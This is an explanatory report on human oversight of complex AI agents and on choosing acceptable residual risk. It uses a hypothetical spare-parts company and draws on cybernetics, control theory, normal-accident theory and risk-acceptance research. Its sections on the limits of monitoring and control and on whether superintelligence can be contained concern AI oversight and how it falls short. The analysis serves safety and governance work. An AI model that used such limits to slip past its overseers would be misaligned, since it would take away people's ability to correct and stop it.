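# Human oversight of complex AI systems and the choice of acceptable residual risk

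## What human oversight and residual risk mean

Human oversight of an AI system means that people deliberately monitor the system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after oversight and every other precaution. Oversight never eliminates the risk from a complex system, so whoever runs one also decides, intentionally or by default, how much risk to accept.

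A hypothetical spare-parts company runs an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions with tools and little human direction. The agent answers suppliers' emails, corrects stock records, issues refunds and pays invoices, taking about 4,000 actions on an ordinary day. If a member of staff needs thirty seconds to read and judge each action, reviewing them all takes just over 33 hours, or more than four people's full working days. The company has one clerk free to do this, and only in the afternoons. Nearly all the actions are harmless, but a few aren't, such as paying a fraudster who copied a supplier's letterhead or overwriting the current stock table with old figures.

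To oversee the agent, the managers need to decide which actions somebody reads, how soon, and how much power that person has to stop them. They also need to decide how much risk to accept from the actions nobody reads, and how much freedom to give the agent. If they let it only draft emails, the clerk could probably keep up, but the company would lose most of what it bought the agent for. These decisions affect one another, since a freer agent requires either more oversight or more tolerance for mistakes.

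### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's behaviour and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, it requires someone who has been assigned the job, trained for it and given a place in the organisation. A warehouse worker who happens to notice a strange refund helps the company but is not exercising oversight.

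On this account, monitoring means that the overseer collects cues until there is enough evidence to act. This can fail in several ways. The log may omit a cue, such as a change to a supplier's bank details yesterday. The clerk may overlook the cue on line 2,311, or see it and take it for routine. Intervention can mean correcting one output, halting the system, escalating the case or retraining the model. It requires a person who is able to act and an action that is still available.

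Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into at least three layers. One of their examples is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. The real-time layer is probably what most people picture as oversight, with someone at a screen. In this layer, a radiologist notices that the tool has misread one patient's scan and corrects the report. In the systemic layer, people look at many cases together, often over days or weeks, and change the system or the work around it. For example, a designer who sees the tool's performance drifting might retrain it. The compliance layer exists to enforce regulations and contracts, and a hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining. One person can fill several of these roles. The radiologist who corrects a report can also tell the people who maintain the tool about a pattern of errors.

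Some problems show up only in aggregate. For example, nobody can tell from a single decision whether a system treats two groups of people differently. An engineer at the parts company can look for such problems by studying a week of refunds as a whole, without reading each one, but she will find them only after the refunds have been paid.

Some definitions of human oversight are narrower. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also starts from supervision by a person who can usually influence the system, but it excludes performance monitoring and engineering decisions. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-authored both papers, so the difference seems to reflect a concept that is still being defined more than a dispute between schools of thought.

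### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides the subject differently, into control and oversight. Control acts before or during the system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Examples are programmed limits and sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments in which software can do no outside damage. Oversight either is part of management and governance or takes place after the event, and it aims to find failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid the next one. The distinction draws partly on research on company boards, where control means the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means watching others act. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" for both.

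Oversight can prevent harm only when it comes with control. An alarm that flags an odd payment, for example, can prevent a loss only if somebody can then block the payment. A firm can have logs, audits and an incident committee and still have no way of stopping a transfer. This is sometimes tolerable, as when banks miss fraud as it happens but find it soon enough to reverse the transaction, but it is a poor plan for anything irreversible.

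Oversight is hard to distinguish from control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. They let management describe this either as two systems, with the inspector overseeing the line, or as one system in which the inspector exercises control, provided the documents make the method and its purpose clear. This is sensible, but it means that factories can classify the same inspection job differently.

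From here on, "oversight" has the broader sense used by Gaube and colleagues, which includes a person stopping a payment before it is sent. "Control" means limits or actions that prevent a failure before or while the system acts. A spending cap in the software is control without human oversight, while a clerk who holds back payment on a suspicious invoice exercises both.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

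The European Union's ethics guidelines for AI list three positions that people can occupy relative to a system's actions, according to *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the law publication In Principle.

According to the Spanish government portal datos.gob.es (2026), a person in the loop approves or corrects each action an AI system proposes before it takes effect. At the parts company, the agent would prepare a payment, and the clerk would have to approve it before it was sent.

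A person on the loop watches the system work and steps in when needed. Aviation has long worked this way. An automatic flight guidance system operates within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, and people monitor it continuously.

A person in command decides whether, when and how to use the system. In the CT example of Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the diagnoses where it has gone wrong, and a governance committee can restrict it to certain groups of patients, without either needing to look at a scan.

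One company can use all of these at once. The clerk might approve payments above £500, a colleague might watch the outgoing email, and a director might bar the agent from payroll.

Manheim and Homewood give reasons to doubt that putting a person in the loop is the safest form of oversight. Some organisations have a human approve decisions that the computer has in effect already made, which makes an automated process look like human judgement. An overseer on the loop has to understand what is happening and react before the harm occurs, and some systems are too fast for that. A clerk who clicks through thousands of payments may well catch fewer bad ones than a colleague who looks closely at fifty that a filter has flagged.

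### When an overseer can be effective

The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warned that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

A human overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, that might mean a stop button that works. For a tool that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking may be enough.

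Epistemic access means that the overseer knows what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what effect that would have. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but it must be good enough for her to oversee the system.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available action and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off.

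Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions. She has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. A racist who oversees an admissions system could have ample power, knowledge and self-control and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour. Milder conflicts are presumably more common. A hiring manager who also checks for unfairness may find that the fair correction means inviting candidates who look weaker on paper, when her main job rewards her for inviting those who look stronger.

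Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The clerk at the parts company can read only a fraction of the actions and knows nothing about the rest. On this account, she is not morally responsible for a bad payment she never saw, whatever her job description says. Gaube and colleagues worry about the same arrangement, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so.

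The conditions also help trace the effects of a design choice. Time pressure mostly reduces knowledge, but an override available for only a split second removes causal power too. Accountability may lead people to pay closer attention because they expect to explain themselves, or it may lead them to stop overriding the system because each override means filing a report.

This conceptual analysis identifies what an overseer needs but gives no figure for how often an overseer who has it will catch a mistake. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Answering that question requires some idea of how much risk is acceptable.

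### Hazard, risk and what remains

The vocabulary of risk comes from product safety, and the basic terms are in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The agent's access to the company's bank account is a hazard even on days when nothing goes wrong. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probability depends partly on the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. So a bank that can reverse a payment within a day lowers the company's risk, although the agent makes as many errors as before. (For AI the definition of harm is rather narrow. Gaube and colleagues also count discrimination and loss of privacy.)

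Residual risk is the risk that remains once risk reduction measures are in place. ISO/IEC give supervision as an example of such a measure, along with protective devices and training, so residual risk is the risk that remains even with oversight. They put inherently safe design first because guards can fail and users can ignore instructions.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure of oversight, which shows how much risk can remain. Suppose that 4 of the agent's 4,000 daily actions are harmful. The clerk reads a random tenth of all actions, recognises 80% of the harmful ones she reads, and stops or repairs 90% of those. Then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072, so she deals with about 7% of the harmful actions, and on average 3.7 a day get through. If she read everything with equal skill, the product would rise to 0.72 and about 1.1 a day would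 still get through. The inputs are made up, and the second case is generous because it assumes that her attention doesn't decline over 4,000 items. The measure also doesn't account for severity, since a wrong stock figure and an emptied account each count as one harmful action, though the second is much worse.

ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context based on society's current values, and they treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some risk.

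The British Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes between accepting a risk and tolerating it. Accepting a risk means being prepared to take it pretty well as it stands. Tolerating it means living with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. This attitude goes with the rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If the managers accept 3.7 harmful actions a day, they can leave things alone, but if they only tolerate that rate, they still have to review it and reduce it where possible.

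This report uses "acceptable risk" in its broader sense, to mean a level of residual risk that those entitled to decide judge low enough for a given use, considering its benefits and the alternatives. A risk threshold is one way to record this judgement. It is the stated level of risk above which nobody may use a system or develop it further.

Definitions don't specify how much risk is acceptable. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard for that industry, which also covers medical software, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels itself. It does allow the criterion for overall residual risk to differ from the criteria for individual risks, which is important for an AI agent because small risks add up over many actions. The parts company's agent takes 4,000 actions a day, or a million over a year of 250 working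 days. If each action had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the risk would look negligible for any single refund, but the agent would cause an average of one disaster a year.

### What makes a system complex

Volume and speed alone don't make a system hard to oversee in the sense meant here. The electronics that control fuel injection in a car engine act too fast for anyone to watch, but no one needs to watch them, because engineers can specify the relevant conditions in advance and build in the limits. Manheim and Homewood trace this idea to early control theory, in which controlling a system depends on knowing it and getting enough feedback from it.

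A complex AI system fails that test partly because it has many interacting parts. The parts company's agent depends on a language model, its instructions, the email server, the stock database, the bank's interface and, increasingly, other firms' software, and a change in one can alter what the rest do. Gaube and colleagues warn that when several AI agents interact, their joint behaviour may be so hard to interpret that real-time oversight becomes infeasible. The tasks are also open-ended. "Sort out this supplier's complaint" has no fixed list of steps. As a result, nobody can list everything the system might do beforehand and write a rule for each case. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that edits the code of a large program. Tests can check the edit, but watching the model make it achieves little, because even the program's developers often don't understand what a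 change will affect.

A system's surroundings also change. When a self-driving car pulls over after a fault and waits for instructions, this precaution depends on someone being there to notice. If the same car is used to deliver parcels with nobody inside, the precaution may fail even though the code is the same.

Managers can take some of the work out of this category. If the parts company lets the agent pay only accounts that a person has already verified, and only up to a fixed sum, then payments become much like the fuel-injection case, because software can enforce the limits on every transaction. The emails remain open-ended, and they probably account for most of the agent's usefulness.

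## Theory on the limits of controlling complex systems

Some limits on oversight do not depend on the overseer's effort. The oldest general result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in animals, machines and organisations, and concerns how many different responses a regulator has.

### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), describing it as a game. One player picks a row of a table, representing a disturbance. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, representing a response, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. In the table below, the clerk at the parts company has two responses to four kinds of disturbance.

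| Disturbance | Stop the invoice payment | Restore the stock backup |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to pay a forged invoice | No harm | Fraudster gets the money |
| Agent overwrites the stock table | Wrong parts go out | No harm |
| Agent refunds a customer twice | Customer keeps the extra money | Customer keeps the extra money |
| Agent emails a customer's prices to a rival | Rival learns the prices | Rival learns the prices |

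Each response prevents harm in only one row, so the clerk can handle at most two of the four disturbances, however alert she is. A third response, cancelling a refund, would cover a third row.

Ashby's general version assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice. The regulator can therefore get the same outcome in at most *c* rows, one for each column. If the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, she can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *r/c*. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least three outcomes remain. Taking logarithms gives V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses), where V, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Ashby wrote that "variety can destroy variety", meaning that only more variety in the responses can lower that minimum.

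A stop button doesn't fit the assumption that a response affects each disturbance differently, because switching the agent off deals with many disturbances at once. Ashby allowed for this by subtracting a further term, which *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page, attributes to buffering. With 64 kinds of disturbance and 8 responses, the minimum is 8 outcomes, but it falls to 2 if each response has the same effect on four kinds of disturbance. The stop button is a simple way to get this benefit, but it also halts all the agent's harmless work.

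Ashby pointed out that the law of requisite variety doesn't depend on experiment, because it is about how anyone can arrange a rectangular table. No invention will therefore overturn it, but the managers also can't use it to find out how many distinct disturbances their agent can cause. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) face a similar difficulty on a larger scale in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They define a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and society's capacity to control them, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure.

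The law also implies that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed her capacity as a channel of communication. At thirty seconds an action, the clerk can read 480 of the agent's 4,000 daily actions in a four-hour afternoon, and extra buttons on her screen won't help her read the other 3,520. *Ashby Ch 11* retells Ashby's example of a dictator who supposedly has total control of a country. As a regulator he has only one man-power, because one person can take in only so much information.

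Ashby contrasted a tortoise's shell, which blocks all sorts of blows without any information about them, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to see each thrust coming. A spending cap works like the shell, and a clerk who reads invoices works like the fencer. A fixed limit such as the cap needs no attention, but it only works against harms that someone can describe in advance.

### Acting on errors and acting on causes

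How well a regulator works also depends on when it receives information. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) distinguishes regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause. A centre in a cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin sense cold air earlier, so the body can start to warm itself before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby argued that regulation by cause can in principle be perfect, while regulation by error can succeed only partly because the regulator needs some error to respond to.

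By this argument, an engineer who studies last week's refunds can reduce next week's bad refunds but can't eliminate them, however skilled she is. A clerk who reads a payment request before the bank acts on it may prevent the loss altogether, provided the problem is visible in the request.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

The same paper is better known for its main theorem, which people often cite as proof that nobody can control a system without a model of it. Conant and Ashby considered a system with states *S*, a regulator with actions *R*, and outcomes *Z* that depend on both. They called regulation successful when it minimized the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much the outcomes vary. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this chooses its action as a function of the system's state, *h*: *S* → *R*.

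The proof considers a regulator that, in some state, sometimes causes one outcome and sometimes another. This regulator isn't optimal, because it could make outcomes less varied by shifting probability towards whichever of the two is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. If several actions produce that outcome, choosing randomly among them has no benefit, so the simplest regulator always picks the same one.

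Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than their paper's title. They conceded that regulators that aren't models may be equally successful, though they considered those unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that a regulator that only copied the system's state would count as a model of it, and that the proof assumes perfect knowledge of that state. Outcomes with low entropy can also be bad, as they would be if a clerk made every payment fail.

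Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a replacement for the original good regulator theorem. They count something as a good regulator if, from a suitable starting point, it and its surroundings stay within an acceptable set of states indefinitely. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. But these beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation and may be trivial, which explains how simple devices can regulate well with no apparent model.

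The theorem therefore doesn't show that the clerk has to understand the language model inside the agent. A rule against paying unverified accounts can work without modelling the agent. However, Wentworth found conditions under which the best regulator must store a real model. The regulator receives information in stages and should store as little as possible, but later information can present it with many different problems, so it has to keep whatever might be relevant. That seems closer to overseeing an open-ended agent than to enforcing a payment rule, although a human overseer is rarely optimal in Wentworth's sense.

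### Known systems and sufficient feedback

Control engineers ask two questions about a system. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines controllability as the capability to move a system around its entire configuration space, and observability as the ability to determine its internal states from its outputs alone. In the standard linear case, an engineer writes

*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*), *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*),

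where *x* is the state, *u* the input and *y* what the instruments show. Rudolf Kalman showed around 1960 that a system with *n* state variables is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*. This means that the input reaches every independent part of the state, either directly or through other parts. Imagine two water tanks with a heater in one of them. If water flows from the heated tank to the other, the heater can influence both temperatures. If no pipe joins them, no setting of the heater controls the second tank.

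The test for controllability requires knowing the matrices *A* and *B*, and the test for observability requires *A* and *C*. Manheim and Homewood conclude that engineers can't design controls that limit a system's failures if the context changes or if nobody constrains what the system may do. Under the internal model principle, a related result summarised in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller can regulate perfectly against a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of whatever generates them.

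Engineers control systems that they know only roughly, typically by assuming that the true system lies within a certain distance of their model and designing for the worst case in that range. For an AI agent that answers suppliers' emails, it is hard to identify the state variables, let alone estimate how wrong a model of them might be. These variables would presumably include the text of every email, the contents of the stock database and whatever other firms' software was doing at the time.

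### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, parts affect each other so fast that there is little time or slack to stop a failure spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department doesn't usually need to be fixed immediately. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

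According to Perrow, complex systems need local discretion because the people nearest to a strange fault have the best chance of working out what is happening, and they must be free to investigate and improvise. Tightly coupled systems need central command, with operators carrying out prescribed steps at once, because there is no time for discussion and one person's improvisation can undo another's. An organisation running a system that is both complex and tightly coupled can't fully meet either need. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices add parts, which create new interactions.

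The parts company faces this problem on a small scale. If an instant payment looks wrong, the clerk needs a fixed rule that lets her block it immediately. If the agent has been sending odd but polite emails to a supplier for a week, she needs time to read the whole exchange and phone someone. When one incident involves both the payment and the emails, the rule may require her to stop everything before she knows what that would break.

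In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran hazardous technology with few serious accidents. They found that the same organisation could switch between authority based on rank and authority based on expertise. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations decisions pass to whoever has the relevant expertise, and a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing. Long training gives people enough shared understanding for their local decisions to fit together. The crews also rely on overlapping checks and constant rehearsal.

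These cases show that Perrow's dilemma isn't absolute, but not how widely the remedy applies. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so we can't tell from their studies how many others adopted the same habits and failed anyway. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that some of the model organisations weren't tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft apart, which gives controllers time to recover from a mistake.

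One weakness of Perrow's theory is that he gave no measure of complexity or coupling, so once a system has failed it is easy to decide that it had both. Despite the disagreement, central rules can work alongside local discretion if people train together and the design gives them time. A company whose AI supplier replaces the model every few months may struggle with the training, because what staff learned about how the old model fails may not apply to the new one.

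### Drift towards the boundary

Even a well-designed organisation can become less safe without anyone deciding that it should. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how in a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured everyday work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, faces an unacceptable workload if it crosses the second, and loses control and has an accident if it crosses the third.

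Managers push work away from the economic boundary by cutting costs. Staff push it away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move work towards the accident boundary, which is usually the hardest of the three to see. People constantly experiment in small ways, and a shortcut that saves an hour brings an immediate reward. If the system has several layers of protection, weakening one may have no visible effect because the others still work.

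At the parts company, the clerk might start by checking every new supplier's bank details by phone. After three months without a fraud, she checks only the large ones. In December, when orders are heavy, her manager raises the limit for "large". Each step is reasonable given what they have seen so far. Rasmussen's model describes how pressures act, but it doesn't predict whether or when an accident will happen. He advised making the boundary visible and teaching people to cope near it, instead of just urging them to be careful. For example, the company might slip a few fake invoices into the clerk's queue and track how many she catches.

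### Connected AI systems

Perrow and Rasmussen mostly wrote about a single plant or organisation and its regulators. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply research on complex systems to AI that many organisations use at once. In linked networks, damage to a few points can spread widely. For example, a power cut can take down the internet, which causes more power cuts. Kolt and colleagues expect similar cascades when many products depend on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies adapt to different tasks. A minor defect in the model can appear in all of those products.

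This weakens the overlapping checks that the aircraft carriers rely on. If the parts company buys a second AI system to check the agent, and both run on the same model, they may miss the same forged invoice. Kolt and colleagues think that manual oversight may be ineffective at this scale and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. But they also warn of feedback loops when AI models evaluate the safety of other AI models. They don't resolve this tension, and it may not have a general solution.

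The limits on control are also a reason to intervene early. When a harm spreads by multiplying, delay multiplies the damage, while the cost of precautions often grows only in proportion to how long they last. If a fault reached twice as many systems each day, a ten-day delay would mean about a thousand times as many systems to repair, but pausing the systems for ten days would cost roughly ten times as much as pausing them for one. However, whoever intervenes early has less information and will stop more things that were harmless.

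Most of this relies on analogies with pandemics, finance and power grids, and Kolt and colleagues leave testing it in specific settings to future work. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues for learning from ecosystems and economies, but accepts that the lessons need adapting. The analogy is probably most useful for deciding what to measure. Kolt and colleagues single out how closely an AI system is connected to others, and expect systems in closed environments to pose less severe risks.

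### What no program can decide

Some computer scientists argue that the limit on control is absolute. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, shows that no program can examine any other program and always answer correctly whether running it would harm people. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

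Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists. For any harmless program *T* and input *I*, we can write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when *T* stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether *T* stops. Turing proved that no method can determine this in general, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy collected impossibility theorems relevant to AI in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023). They concluded that the theorems based on deduction rule out a 100% guarantee of security, but that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on too many hidden assumptions, to apply widely.

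The halting problem proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but a particular program may still be checkable. Programmers have proved important properties of compilers and operating-system kernels, largely because they wrote those programs with proof in mind. A time limit also removes the difficulty in the proof, since a program that the computer cuts off after an hour certainly stops.

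The theorem also allows a checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe and rejects all the others without determining whether they are harmful. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, and for a sufficiently open-ended agent it might reject nearly everything.

For the parts company, someone would first have to define harm precisely enough for a checker to use, and that is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability. Whether a payment is harmful depends on who really owns the bank account, which no one can learn by analyzing the agent's code.

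### Provable guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes working within these limits by using a system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, so nobody has to read the AI's actions one at a time to know that it will stay within the specification.

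Such a proof is only as good as the world model. Perrow's complex systems fail through interactions that nobody anticipated, and those interactions are likely to be missing from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that a world model may include uncertainty and that people can inspect and improve it, which they can't do with an engineer's hunch. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain how anyone would build a good enough model of, for example, the company's dealings with its suppliers.

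Manheim and Homewood wrote in July 2025 that this work would enable reliable world models with provable claims, replacing the limits engineers devise separately for each application. They treated it as still to come, and thought it far from clear that anyone could ever robustly control the most advanced AI systems. For open-ended agents, provable safety appears to remain a research goal in 2026. Its first uses will probably be in narrow areas where people can already write down the rules. The company could plausibly obtain a proof that its payment software never sends more than £500 to an unverified account, but a proof that the agent will never mislead a supplier is much further away.

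An AI safety textbook, in the *Conclusion* to its chapter on complex systems, recommends continuing, flexible efforts and rejects the idea that AI safety is a mathematical puzzle with a permanent solution. A company can combine the two approaches, relying on mathematical proof for its payment limits and on people for its correspondence.

### Design options

These theories differ on how much control is possible, but they support similar design changes. The most direct is to permit fewer actions. Limiting the agent to verified accounts removes many rows of Ashby's table, so the clerk needs fewer responses. It also makes the system's permitted actions easier to specify, as both control engineering and formal proof require. However, the limits make the agent less useful, as they do for an agent that only drafts emails.

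Slack means spare time or capacity between an action and its consequences. The company might hold every payment to a new supplier until the following evening, so that the clerk, who works only in the afternoons, would see each one before the money left. She could then stop a bad payment instead of dealing with the loss afterward. Suppliers would wait longer, though, and Rasmussen's account suggests that managers will be tempted to shorten the hold after a few months without problems.

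Looser coupling limits how far a mistake spreads. The agent could edit a copy of the stock table, and staff could merge the changes into the real table each night after a few checks. The warehouse would then work from figures up to a day old. Checking the agent with a system built on a different model may also help, although models trained on similar data could still share some faults.

Finally, the company can make actions reversible. Oversight after the event can't prevent every error, as Conant and Ashby argued, but that matters less if someone can easily undo the error. With backups, for example, the company can restore a damaged stock table. But it can't undo an email that reveals a customer's prices to a rival, so it has to restrict or delay emails, or accept the risk.

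## How a level of acceptable risk is chosen

The parts company's managers still have to decide what risk of the agent leaking a customer's prices in an email is acceptable. Regulators of power stations, aircraft and chemical plants have made similar decisions for decades, and most proposals for AI borrow their methods.

### People accept options

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide for the US nuclear regulator, that people accept options rather than risks alone, and that each option brings a risk along with its costs and benefits.

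Some made-up figures for the agent's emails show why this matters. Suppose that each leak costs the company £8,000 in lost business.

| What the agent may do | Yearly saving | Expected leaks a year | Saving after leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send emails at once | £60,000 | 3 | £36,000 |
| Send emails after an afternoon check | £45,000 | 0.5 | £41,000 |
| Draft emails only | £10,000 | 0 | £10,000 |

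The afternoon check is the best option, so the managers accept one leak every two years. If the clerk left and nobody else could do the check, their best option would be to let the agent send emails at once and accept three leaks a year, even though they would dislike leaks just as much. Nobody can say how many leaks are acceptable until somebody has listed the alternatives, so whoever makes the list has a good deal of power. For example, a software supplier who offers only full autonomy or no agent at all can make a large risk look reasonable.

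Fischhoff and colleagues compared professional judgement, formal analysis and comparison with risks that people already bear, and thought none of them adequate alone.

With professional judgement, engineers, doctors or other specialists decide what is safe enough, using their experience and the written standards of their field. This is quick, and most everyday safety decisions are probably made this way. But knowing how a machine fails does not give specialists any special authority on how much failure other people should accept. The method also relies on experience, and AI agents are too new for anyone to have decades of experience running them.

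In formal analysis, someone lists the consequences of each option, estimates their probabilities, assigns them values and chooses the option with the best total, as in the table. Critics object that the numbers hide value judgements, such as the price of a lost life, and leave out whatever can't be priced. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) blames biased use of the method rather than the method itself. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a manager who wants the agent to run freely can usually find a reason to assign a low value to a leak, such as £4,000.

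### Comparison with existing risks

The American engineer Chauncey Starr gave the comparative approach its best-known form, revealed preference, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, so he could infer from accident statistics what risks people accept. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit as the money people spent on an activity or earned from it. By his estimates, people accepted about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from those that others imposed on them. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity worth twice as much.

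The main objection is that people often put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. A miner in a town with one employer doesn't endorse the mine's death rate by going to work. Otway and Cohen, in *Revealed Preferences*, examined the merits of the approach and the validity of Starr's figures, and pointed out that researchers can also survey people about their preferences.

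Regulators still often set limits by comparison. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed several hazardous industries and found that most regulators appear to have copied their limits from another industry or country. Shipping regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airline revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would suit AI, because revenue may miss benefits such as scientific advances.

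The parts company can make a simpler comparison, between the agent and the staff who used to pay the invoices. If staff overpaid two invoices a month, there is some case for accepting an agent that overpays one. That case is weaker if staff overpaid by £30 and the agent sometimes overpays by £30,000.

### Asking people directly

Fischhoff and four colleagues tried the survey method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles and nuclear power. Participants judged the risk or the benefit of each, then said whether its current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

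Participants judged most current risks to be too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. Perceived risk and perceived benefit had little systematic relationship. But the levels of risk that participants called acceptable did rise with benefit, and they also depended on how much dread a hazard inspired and how unfamiliar it was. The sample was small and unusual, but almost forty years later a more diverse group of US residents ranked the risks in nearly the same order, though dread had more influence than before.

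People can be expected to make strict demands of AI systems, because the systems are unfamiliar and some inspire dread. Research on self-driving cars supports this. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept a traffic risk at various frequencies, for cars with or without a human driver. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Half of the respondents would broadly accept the risk only if it were about a hundredth of the current one.

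Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found similarly extreme demands in three studies with 4,566 participants, and traced them partly to people's belief that they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't seem safer than they are. Strict demands can also lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), at the research organisation RAND, compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes during the wait.

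Few surveys about advanced AI measure what level of risk people would tolerate. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Taken literally, "proven safe" leaves no room for residual risk, but some respondents may have meant about as much proof as they expect for a new medicine. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. They estimated how severe various AI harms would be over five years under two scenarios, and assigned responsibility for reducing them. These judgments help set priorities, but two experts who agree that a disaster has a 1% probability can still disagree about whether that is acceptable.

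### Fixed numerical limits

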